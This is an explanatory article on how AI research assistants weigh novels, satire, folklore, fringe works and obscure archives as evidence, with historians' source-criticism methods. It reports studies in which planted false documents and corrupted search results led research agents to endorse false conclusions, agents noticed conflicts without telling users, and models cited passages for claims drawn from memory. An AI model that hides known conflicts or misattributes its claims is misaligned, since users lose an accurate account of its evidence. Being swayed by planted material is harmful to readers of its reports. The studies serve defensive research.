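# How AI research assistants should weigh fiction, folklore and obscure archives as evidence

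## What the problem is and what a source can be evidence of

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer or report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one under the name "deep research". Most of what these assistants read comes from the open web, which includes court judgments and census tables but also novels, jokes, ghost stories and theories that specialists abandoned long ago. Some of this material refers to archives that hardly anyone can check. Historians have learned a good deal from novels and legends, so an assistant that discards all such material loses real evidence. But if it takes the material at face value, it will eventually report an invention as fact, as chatbots did with bixonimania, a disease that a researcher made up. The assistant therefore has to weigh each source, which requires knowing what that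 source could be evidence of.

### From question to report

The user types a question and the assistant drafts a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the plan before the research starts and restrict the search to chosen websites. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes the whole loop as plan, search, read, iterate, output. A typical task for Google's agent takes about 80 searches and 250,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the larger version may take 160 searches and 900,000 tokens. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) observes that research agents in general have converged on much the same loop.

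*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tools that AI research assistants use to gather evidence. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets of a line or two of text, and a fetch returns the text of one page. Doubtful sources are harder to spot from a snippet. A snippet from a satirical newspaper looks like one from any other newspaper, and a snippet from a novel can pass for memoir, because the assistant has to open the link to see the title page and the publisher's description. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 review the logs of two agents working on a test of hard-to-find facts. It flagged reliance on snippets in 17 of 100 runs for one agent and 20 of 100 for the other.

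The system then writes its report. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a model that evaluates its material critically at this stage and looks for inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues examined two other systems, and GPT-5 judged that 10 out of 100 reports from one and 23 out of 100 from the other had overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one source.

Many systems also divide the labour. In the open-source systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, took apart, "searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" turn the condensed text into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues liken this to a game of telephone. They sampled sentences from each component and compared them with the material that the same component had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the snippets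 that searchers took from single documents had something wrong with them. For summaries that covered every document a query had returned, the figure was 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final reports. About 31% of its errors were hallucinations, statements that nothing in its input fully supported, and the rest were faults of citation. (An automatic judge did the scoring, and it matched human annotators on 76% of sentences, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

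A perfect score on such a test would not solve this problem, because the test only compares a sentence with its source. A sentence can match a novel exactly and still be false about the real world.

### Retrieved and learned claims

Language models train on enormous collections of text and can reproduce much of it unaided, so some sentences in a report come from training alone. A *retrieved claim* is a statement the model takes from a document it has opened during the task. A *learned claim* looks the same in the report, but the model produces it from its training, with no document attached.

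AI research assistants tend to add claims learned in training when a report's outline includes something their search didn't find. Yu and colleagues, again using GPT-5 as the judge, found content that the retrieved sources didn't support in 25 of 100 reports by one system and 80 of 100 by another. Google advises users to tell its agent explicitly to mark missing figures as unavailable instead of estimating them.

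A citation does not establish where a model got a claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer a question from a set of passages, then changed a fact in those passages, typically a date, to a false one and asked again. If a model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The rate depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still cited a passage, even though that passage now gave a different date. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a sentence did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

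The large commercial assistants may have quite different rates. The explanation from Abbas and colleagues is more worrying because it does not obviously depend on model size. They suggest that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has already written. One encouraging result was that, in about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave both the date in the passage and the date from its memory, and objected to the source, much as a careful reader of a doubtful document would.

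Asking a model where it got a claim is less useful than it sounds. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions with a document in front of them, then removed or replaced the document and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. On their main task, removing or replacing the document never changed the reply. When they copied in the stored internal state from another run, in which the model had given the same answer with a different document, every reply followed the copied state. The models evidently relied on a trace left from answering and did not check the document again. The study does not establish how accurate such replies are in general. External methods for telling whether an answer came from the document or from memory also perform near chance when the two overlap,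 according to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026).

Readers usually can't check a model's training data, because developers often keep it private. OLMo, an open model, is an exception. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace* a tool that searches all 3.2 billion of its training documents. When OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Such overlap is harmless in a story, but the model also learned its facts from this collection, and a learned claim carries no record of which kind of document it came from. Liu and colleagues warn that even a word-for-word match is neither a citation nor proof that the document influenced the output. An assistant does best to treat a learned claim as a hint about where to search, and to include it in the report only after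 opening a document that supports it.

### The doubtful sources

Opening a document is only a start, because the document may be any of the following.

*Fiction* is writing whose author is free to invent, and whose readers are supposed to know it. According to a passage at History News Network, the novelist may "conceive and adjust detail so as to meet the demands of art", while the historian has to stay within what the sources give. The running example in what follows is *Mary Barton*, Elizabeth Gaskell's 1848 novel about Manchester mill workers. *Satire* is writing whose author states something false or outrageous to make a point about something real. In 1729 Jonathan Swift proposed that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and a reader who takes the proposal literally gets Swift's opinion backwards.

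*Folklore* is the stories, songs, sayings and customs that people pass on by retelling, usually with no known author. The ballads of Robin Hood are an example. A *fringe source* makes claims that specialists in the field have rejected or never examined. Specialists rejected Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* (1950), which claims that Venus began as a comet thrown out by Jupiter. A claim that no specialist has examined could still be right.

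An *obscure archive* is a collection of records that few people have used and that is hard to consult, such as the only copy of a defunct fire insurer's ledgers, held in a county record office. An *unverifiable source* is a cited source that the assistant or its reader cannot open or confirm to exist. The classic example is a footnote to "a letter in the possession of the family", but an ordinary web page also counts if the site blocks automated visitors. One agent in the logs of Yu and colleagues ran into such barriers 392 times in 4,666 steps. A person with a browser might have opened many of those pages immediately.

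The categories overlap because some describe what a text is (fiction, satire, folklore, fringe) and others describe how far anyone can check it (obscure, unverifiable). A folk tale that was recorded only in a collector's notebook, now lost, is both folklore and unverifiable.

### Evidence of what?

Whether a source is good evidence depends on what it is supposed to be evidence of. For example, *Mary Barton* has a chapter in which a cotton mill burns down. The novel is excellent evidence that Gaskell wrote a scene about a mill fire, fair evidence that readers in 1848 found such a fire plausible, and poor evidence that the mill in the story ever burned or even existed.

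Historians have long used novels as evidence for the middle kind of claim. Aydelotte argued in *The England of Marx and Mill as Reflected in Fiction* that English literature began to deal with the social problems of the industrial revolution on a major scale only in the 1840s. The novels are direct evidence for that claim, whether or not any event in them took place.

The table compares types of source across three kinds of claim. Its entries are starting points for judgement, and a particular document can be stronger or weaker evidence than its entry indicates.

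| Source | What the author or teller put into words | What people of the time believed or found plausible | That the events happened or the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Strong | Fair | Poor |
| Satire | Strong | Fair, for a reader who sees the joke | Poor |
| Folk tale | Strong for the version someone wrote down | Fair | Poor by itself |
| Fringe work | Strong | Fair for its followers, poor for everyone else | Poor |
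| Record in an obscure archive | Strong, if genuine | Fair | Often good, if the writer was in a position to know |
| Unverifiable source | Poor until someone opens it | Poor until someone opens it | Poor until someone opens it |

Whether a source is primary or secondary also depends on the claim. A *primary source* comes from the time in question or from someone who took part, and a *secondary source* is a later account based on other sources. A history of Manchester written in 1950 is a secondary source on the fires of the 1830s but a primary source on what historians thought in 1950. A primary source can still be false, as when an insurance clerk lies in a ledger. This is one reason to ask for a document's *provenance*, the record of who made it, when, from what, and who has held it since.

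A source's general reliability is its track record, the share of its statements that turn out to be right. Credibility belongs to a single statement, and historians test each one even when they trust the author. The plot of *Mary Barton* is invented, but a passing detail about what a mill hand ate for supper may well be accurate, because Gaskell had little reason to make it up and Manchester readers would have noticed a mistake. An encyclopaedia with an excellent record may still contain a sentence that a contributor copied from a joke. The track record therefore gives the assistant only a reasonable starting expectation about any one statement.

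### Leads, support and likelihood ratios

A *lead* is a statement good enough to suggest where to look, but not to support a conclusion. Gaskell's chapter is a lead that might send an assistant to the Manchester newspapers of the period to look for real mill fires. If the assistant finds one, the report should cite the newspaper as support. The report can still cite the novel for claims about Gaskell or her readers. The assistant makes a mistake if it looks for confirmation, finds three web pages that retell the plot, and counts them as independent evidence of a fire.

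The difference between a lead and support is one of degree, and the *likelihood ratio* measures the degree. It is the number of times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the report if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the report if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the report is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against the claim. If the chance of the claim before seeing the report is written as odds, multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

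Suppose someone wants to know whether a particular Manchester mill burned down in 1839, and starts with a 10% chance that it did, or odds of 1 to 9. (All the figures here are invented.) If the mill burned, a novel like Gaskell's might include a mill fire 12 times in 100. If it didn't, the novel might still include one 10 times in 100, because novelists often write about fires. The likelihood ratio is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2, so finding a mill fire in the novel moves the odds to 1.2 to 9 and raises the chance from 10% to about 12%.

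Now suppose the insurer's ledger records a payment on that mill. If the mill burned, there might be a 60% chance that such an entry was made and survived. If it didn't burn, there might be a 2% chance that fraud or confusion with another mill produced the entry. The entry is therefore 30 times as likely if the mill burned, which raises the odds of a fire from 1:9 to 30:9, and the probability from 10% to about 77%. By these figures, the ledger supports the claim that the mill burned, while the novel is only a lead to investigate.

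The ratio depends on both the source and the claim. For the claim that readers of 1848 regarded mill fires as a real danger, the same chapter might have a ratio of 4. Nobody knows such numbers precisely, and an assistant doesn't need to state them. They are useful mainly because estimating them requires asking a question that both people and models easily skip: how likely is it that this text would exist, and read as it does, if the claim were false?

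The first step is to establish how well language models judge sources. The next is to determine what each document is and whether its author could have known what it claims, treating fiction, satire and hoaxes separately from folklore. The assistant, or the person checking it, then traces the claim to its origin and combines the sources, allowing for any that copied one another. The last steps are to assign a grade, record and word each claim, and check the finished report.

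## How well language models judge the sources they are given

An assistant may repeat a claim from a bad source because it failed to recognise the source as bad, or because it recognised this and used the source anyway. A model that can't tell a short story from an encyclopaedia needs someone to sort its sources, while a model that can tell them apart needs some way to apply that judgement when it writes. Experiments published since August 2025 have found both faults. More surprisingly, they have repeatedly found that models use sources they can identify as unreliable.

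### Fan fiction beside an encyclopaedia

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) set out to measure the media literacy of language models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write documents about made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven kinds of source: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the anonymous and often satirical forum 4chan, the amateur story site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial text with no named author. Each document was labelled with its supposed source. Because the subjects were invented, a model could find the answers only in the documents, not in its training.

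The prompt in each of the three tasks includes an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the simplest task, the model receives one bad document among 15 irrelevant web pages and a question that only the bad document answers, so it should reply that it doesn't know. Another task adds a reliable document with a slightly different figure. For example, an encyclopaedia puts a disability institute's budget at $11 billion and a character in a story recalls $9.5 billion, so the model should answer $11 billion. In the last task, the model writes a short factual summary based on one good and one bad document, and should leave out anything that appears only in the bad one.

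The table shows how often four models failed when the bad document was fan fiction and the good document, if any, was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

All but GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were much better than GPT-4o at choosing between two contradictory figures, so they could evidently identify the more reliable document. But when o3 was given only the story, it almost always repeated the story's figure, and it included more fan fiction in its summaries than GPT-4o did. One likely reason is that the two documents in the summary task contain different facts rather than conflicting versions of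 the same fact, so a model can include both without choosing between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, did best, but its failure rate rose to 24.7% when the reliable document was in the style of Wikipedia, and to between 57% and 67% when the unreliable one came from Reddit.

Ahdritz and Kleiman reproduce parts of Gemini's reasoning from one failure involving an invented agency. While planning its summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", but that it might use the story to illustrate activities such as grant programmes if another document corroborated them. No other document did, but Gemini still wrote in its draft that the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants", and its final summary named a Climate Resilience Grant Program, which existed only in the story. The final summary kept the "may" without explaining it, so a reader couldn't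 have known that the programme came from fan fiction.

These scores belong to models that were already available by mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on later ones.

### Statistics that cannot be true

A source that looks professional but contains an impossible number is harder to recognize as unreliable than fan fiction, which has a telltale style and web address. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on such professional-looking sources in *Trust, but Don't Verify*: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

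Each trial was a workplace message thread with four sources: a senior figure, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third-party reference. All four commented on the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model had to settle on one estimate. Pradhan and Goley varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst and how the analyst presented the claim. The analyst either stated the claim without support or added a plausible description of the method, with or without statistics. In some trials the method was sound but the statistics were impossible, and in others the method was jargon that did not fit the question.

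They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

An SPI of 0 means the model adopted the others' figure, and an SPI of 1 means it adopted the analyst's. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%. The upper end of that range gives an SPI of (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

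The analyst in that thread reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is 0.06 percentage points wide. With 2,400 customers, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide (2 × 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 2,400)). Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method raised the SPI a good deal, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further rise, averaged over the models and three scenarios. They should have added nothing, and might have made a careful reader doubt the rest of the message. Jargon that did not fit the question gave the analyst hardly any more influence than a bare assertion.

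The same models often caught these errors when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review the statistics. In the retention scenario, they named the exact flaw in 95% to 100% of reviews. In a public health scenario, where the analyst reported an implausibly high correlation, five of the six models named it in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. Inside the thread, the three Claude models questioned the impossible retention interval in only 15% to 29% of their written reasoning. Even after questioning it, they endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

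Results varied widely between the scenarios behind the 74% figure. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% if all counted equally. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a share of 60% for the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so for these models the impossible interval neither raised nor lowered the analyst's share compared with the method alone. In a marketing scenario, the models mostly failed to recognise the flaw, a p-value too small for the experiment to produce. None found it in more than 23% of reviews, even in isolation. The clearest case of a model recognising a flaw but not using that information was in public health, where Opus 4.5 identified the bad correlation in 96% of reviews, yet the analyst's share rose from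 75% with valid statistics to 84% with impossible ones.

Presentation mattered most when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. This is worrying when an assistant reads fringe sources, because a well-written fringe paper also disagrees with everyone else and describes a method in the language of the field.

### False documents in a long investigation

A research assistant works for longer than this and can look things up, so it might be able to recover. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using a framework called MisKnow-Agent. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. In a pilot on China's financial industry, for example, the false conclusion was that the trust sector would grow fastest. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named an institution of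 high, medium or low standing as their source. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools all classified as misleading, 5,933 in total.

They then added the documents to the pages that two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could find. Each system ran on three models. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. No report reached the false conclusion when no documents were planted, but 54.7% did when one was. All three models were among the five that had classified every document as misleading.

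| What varied | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the document appeared | 40.5% before the research began, 44.2% during it, 85.5% just before the final write-up |
| Style | 61.0% for a paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article, 37.5% for a social media post |
| Standing of the institution | 61.0% for high, 57.7% for medium, 46.2% for low |
| Place in the search results | 66.2% at the front, 65.5% spread out, 64.5% at the back |

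The stage at which a false document appeared made the biggest difference. If it appeared early, it could be dropped during the rest of the research, and WebThinker in particular seems to have lost or displaced some of this material as it condensed its notes. There was little chance of this when a document appeared just before the write-up. An assistant should therefore be most careful about a source it finds late, when it may accept the source to fill the last gap in a report. A document's style also mattered more than the standing of its institution, which fits Pradhan and Goley's finding that models respond to writing that sounds carefully analytical.

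Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, supplying the false documents as files and leaving its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three. Extra documents made little difference to the open systems. When the three documents named an institution of low standing, Gemini's rate was 8%. So at least one commercial product discounted weak sources when the weakness was visible.

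### Newer models

Three studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that models newer than those in the SMeL Test still have the problem, though the studies measure different things.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate misjudging a source from failing to act on the judgement. They asked 13 models, the latest of which was GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a news site gave a different number and asked again. The 132 sites had reliability scores from earlier research. A model that weighs its sources should move further towards the number from a more reliable site. The correlation between reliability and the size of the move averaged about 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with a site's popularity was 0.07. GPT-5 was better than older models at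 keeping a correct answer and at moving towards the truth, but its correlation with reliability was still 0.03.

In another condition, the models rated each site before answering again. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they misjudged quite a few sites. How much they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they didn't fully act on those either. Better knowledge of news sites would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

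Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote a search tool's results to give a wrong but plausible answer, such as that Olaf Scholz is the current German chancellor. Across 14 models, agents gave the false answer 68.0% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave it roughly half the time. On questions these four had answered correctly without searching, the false results changed their answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

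Some of this deference is reasonable because models search to find out what has changed since training, but that doesn't justify deferring on facts that don't change. All 14 models in the main test could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the corrupted results. The agents also did not tell users about conflicts they had identified. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false answer, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

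*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, the newest model in any of these experiments, in August 2026. The model had to report a colour code for an item or abstain. When a retrieved record contained a false code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. The task was artificial and there were few trials, but a recent model could still accept an unsupported record. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026, so current failure rates may be considerably lower.

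### Whether the tests create the gap

Most of these experiments use machine-written documents, ask for a single answer and supply only a few sources. Each of these conditions could make models seem worse at judging sources than they are in ordinary use.

Machine-written documents may not resemble real ones, so Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested the models on 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a trivial contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models did worse than on the synthetic documents, so the synthetic documents are unlikely to have created the problem. GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. The two articles in each pair were similar in style, which gave the models fewer cues.

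In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three open models rated the credibility of AI-written false narratives and genuine information on the same topics, using a seven-point scale. The genuine material scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. If models rate AI-written falsehoods nearly as credible as genuine information, the documents of Zhu and colleagues may be more persuasive than an ordinary hoax, which may affect the size of the effect they found. The documents may also be typical of what the web increasingly contains.

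A more serious objection is that some of these tests require a single answer. A good researcher whose only source was a story might write that the institute's budget is $9.5 billion according to a piece of fan fiction. That would be accurate and possibly useful, but the SMeL Test counts anything other than abstention as a failure, and its contradiction task marks a model wrong for giving both figures. Pradhan and Goley also required one number, but they ran another version in which the model only had to pick the source it would rely on most. Models picked the analyst with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of trials, and the analyst with a bare claim in 7% to 36%. The systems that Zhu and colleagues tested could respond freely, including with a refutation, but still endorsed the false conclusion more often than not. Requiring a single answer probably inflates failure rates on the SMeL Test,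 especially for the task with only one relevant document, but it can't explain the other results.

SMeL uses at most two relevant documents and Pradhan and Goley use four messages, so a model has little to check a claim against. A real assistant reads dozens of pages, and the lower adoption rates for documents that arrived early in the research suggest that the extra reading helps. But the assistant also has more to keep track of. Ahdritz and Kleiman observed that Gemini's warnings to itself tended to fade as its reasoning went on, and this would presumably get worse over a longer task.

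Another doubt concerns what it means for a model to have "recognised" a bad source. Pradhan and Goley tested recognition by asking for a critical review. Under that prompt, all six models also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Zhu and colleagues gave their five checkers search tools and asked them to judge one document at a time. Both studies show what models can do when asked to assess a source, but a research assistant has to think of doing so itself while busy with another task.

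The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Existing benchmarks check only parts of it.

### Warnings, labels and checks

Pradhan and Goley tested three ways of telling models to be careful with sources. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. An instruction to verify the statistics lowered several models' trust in impossible statistics, but also in valid ones. Sonnet 4.5's SPI fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for lowered its SPI by 0.45 for impossible statistics, but still lowered it by 0.30 for valid ones.

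Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism, but in their figures two models did distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones. When instructed to verify statistics, Opus 4.5 cut its SPI by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 cut its SPI by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively, although a checklist written by someone who already knows the error isn't much use in practice.

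Their study of the models' internal states suggests why warnings make models more suspicious of everything, not just the bad number. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal states of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 whether the statistics were valid, using examples from one scenario and testing on another. When the models read only the analyst's message, the classifiers scored 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models read the full thread, the scores dropped to 0.52 and 0.56. The classifiers could no longer find the information a model would need to direct its suspicion at the bad number.

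Labels on individual sources have done only slightly better. Yang and colleagues labelled corrupted search results as having low reliability and told six models to take the labels into account, which reduced adoption of the false answer from 75.4% to 70.3%. Which source the label named made little difference, with adoption at 72.2% for Reuters and 72.0% for Reddit. Bronder added extra fields to the false record, including one that marked it "unchecked". Claude Opus 5 adopted the record's code in 15 of 24 trials with the fields and 14 of 24 without them. But the fields made the model reject correct records, and it gave the right code for them in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12.

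In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and in some trials stated how often the source of the hint was right. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The likelihood ratio of its hint is then r ÷ ((1 − r) ÷ 3). At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, so the hint gives no information, and at 0% accuracy the ratio is 0, so the hinted answer must be wrong. The models still moved towards the hinted answer in both cases, though they did move away from an option when the hint said outright that it was wrong. Larger models may well handle this better, but the result is a reason not to rely on a reliability score alone to stop an unreliable claim from swaying a model.

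Asking a model to rate its sources before it answers has had mixed results. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, it raised the correlation between the models' moves and the published reliability scores from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers raised its score on a test of common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

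Making the model check the claim looks more promising. When Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool to look up the correct code, the model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false one. However, the tool was always right, and web searches are not. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they told agents to verify conflicting results with further searches. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and accuracy on uncorrupted results stayed at 94.2%. Telling agents to compare the results with what they already knew cut adoption further, to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy to 90.9%.

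Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted 60% to 76% of the false conclusions without either. Prompting it to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated lowered the range to 37% to 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead gave a range of 20% to 58%, depending on the model. Using both defences lowered the rate to 15% in the best case, but one model did worse with both than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of pages as the original agent, so it could find the same false document and treat it as confirmation.

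### Too much suspicion

A model can also dismiss a source too quickly, which matters for archives and folklore because much of their good material is unfamiliar or odd. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet failed to report about a third of the conflicting claims in official-sounding documents as written. When it reasoned step by step, it often treated a document as parody or a thought experiment, and it was also suspicious of correct but counterintuitive claims. An assistant like that could mistake a strange but genuine ledger entry for parody.

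Obscurity can count against a source in the same way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a case where the open model Llama 3.3 rated a website's credibility as low because it couldn't find any information about it. The rating happened to match the one from Media Bias/Fact Check, but the same reasoning would give most county record offices a low rating too. A model that has no information about a source should look for some, and rate the source "unknown" until it finds it.

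Models also judge a speaker partly by whether the speaker suits the subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, although people in an earlier study across 24 countries had found the physicist more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them meaningless, the models mostly switched to the physicist.

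In another experiment, Guan invented a village where one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credence when he offered a natural explanation for another local event, such as a summer fever, but hardly any more when he blamed spirits. This is defensible, since a good record with rivers is weak evidence about spirits. The models also gave less weight to his natural explanations if he credited a river spirit with his forecasts, which is harder to defend because his record was the same. Much folklore comes from people like him, who may blame a spirit for a flood and still be right about how high the water rose.

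## Establishing what a document is and whether its author could know

The models in those experiments recognised a bad source more often when someone asked them a pointed question about it. Historians have used lists of such questions for well over a century. In *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos (1904) divide theirs into external and internal criticism. *External criticism* tests whether a document is what it purports to be: who made it, when, where and from what, and whether the text has changed since. *Internal criticism* tests what a genuine document means, and whether its author could know what it states and meant to tell the truth. External criticism comes first because the supposed author's honesty is irrelevant if someone else forged the document.

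Langlois and Seignobos call a document of completely unknown author, place and date "good for nothing". By that standard, much of the web would be useless as evidence. Owens and Padilla (2020), in *Digital sources and digital archives*, apply the method to scans, emails and websites. They quote a newer manual, by Howell and Prevenier (2001), which adds the questions of why and how a source survived and why it ended up in a particular archive or library.

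### The questions in order

The last two columns of this table rest on practical judgement about what is online, not on any measurement.

| Question | What an assistant can check by search | What usually needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it, when and where? | Title page, catalogue entry, events it mentions, words too modern for its date | Handwriting, paper, ink, typewriter |
| What did its author copy? | Earlier texts with the same wording | Sources that exist only on paper |
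| Who has held it since? | Custody notes in the catalogue, earlier authors who cite it | The archive's own registers and staff |
| Is this copy faithful? | Page image against transcription, one edition against another | Copy against original |
| What do the words mean? | Dictionaries and other documents of the period | Local usage, abbreviations, private jokes |
| Could the author know? | Where the author was, when the author wrote, named informants | Whether someone in that post would have seen such things |
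| Did the author have reason to lie, or a chance to err? | Purpose, employer, audience, the author's other statements | Motives that only a specialist in the period would recognise |

Forgers tend to supply a very precise author and date, so a name on a document creates only a presumption of authorship. Langlois and Seignobos mention Vrain-Lucas, who forged autographs of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene for a credulous French collector. To test a claimed date, they compare the handwriting, language and set formulas with those of documents whose origin is certain. They also place the document between the latest event its author knew about and the next one the author would surely have mentioned. A language model can do some of this quickly, for instance by looking for a word from the 1920s in a letter dated 1870, but it cannot test the ink.

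The insurer's ledger from the mill fire example shows how to apply these questions together (these details are invented too). The catalogue dates the ledger to 1835–1842, and a solicitor gave it to the record office in 1961. A clerk could still have recopied it later, which someone would have to check by looking at the binding. The entry reads "Mill, Ancoats, loss by fire, £400". A loss might mean one burnt floor, so the entry doesn't show that the mill burned down. The clerk copied a surveyor's report in an office, so the entry is second-hand and relies on the surveyor's eyesight and honesty. The mill owner had a reason to inflate the £400 but would have struggled to invent a fire in a crowded street.

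The fire is therefore more credible than the sum, although both come from the same ledger line. Langlois and Seignobos put facts like the fire in a special class because people rarely lie about something that anyone nearby could check, and rarely make a mistake about something so large. Incidental details, like the mill hand's supper in *Mary Barton*, are often sound as well, because even a liar needs true facts to set the lie in.

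Langlois and Seignobos warn against assuming that authentic official documents in archives are also sincere. An official who has to follow a form will report that everything went according to the form. A signature on the minutes of a meeting shows that the signer agreed to them, but not that the signer attended. Clerks fill blanks by guesswork, and generals describe battles from their officers' reports. Memoirs written decades after the events deserve the same caution as second-hand accounts, even though the author was there. Vivid and precise detail proves nothing by itself, and AI research assistants should keep this in mind because models readily trusted an analyst who described a plausible method.

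Langlois and Seignobos ask what interest the author thought he had in lying, rather than what interest a modern reader would have had. Charles IX of France, for example, boasted falsely that he had organised the massacre of St Bartholomew's Day. A modern reader might believe this because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage, but Charles wanted people to think he was responsible.

Such a list can supply a reason to doubt almost anything, as the checklist of statistical errors did for some models. The questions about facts that are hard to invent should help correct this, because they can raise confidence as well as lower it, but none of those experiments tried the historian's full list. *Explanatory genealogies and historical testimony* (2008) develops a theory of testimony along lines Seignobos first sketched. The task in that theory is to explain how a statement came to exist, which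 is close to the question behind the likelihood ratio.

### What a catalogue reference shows

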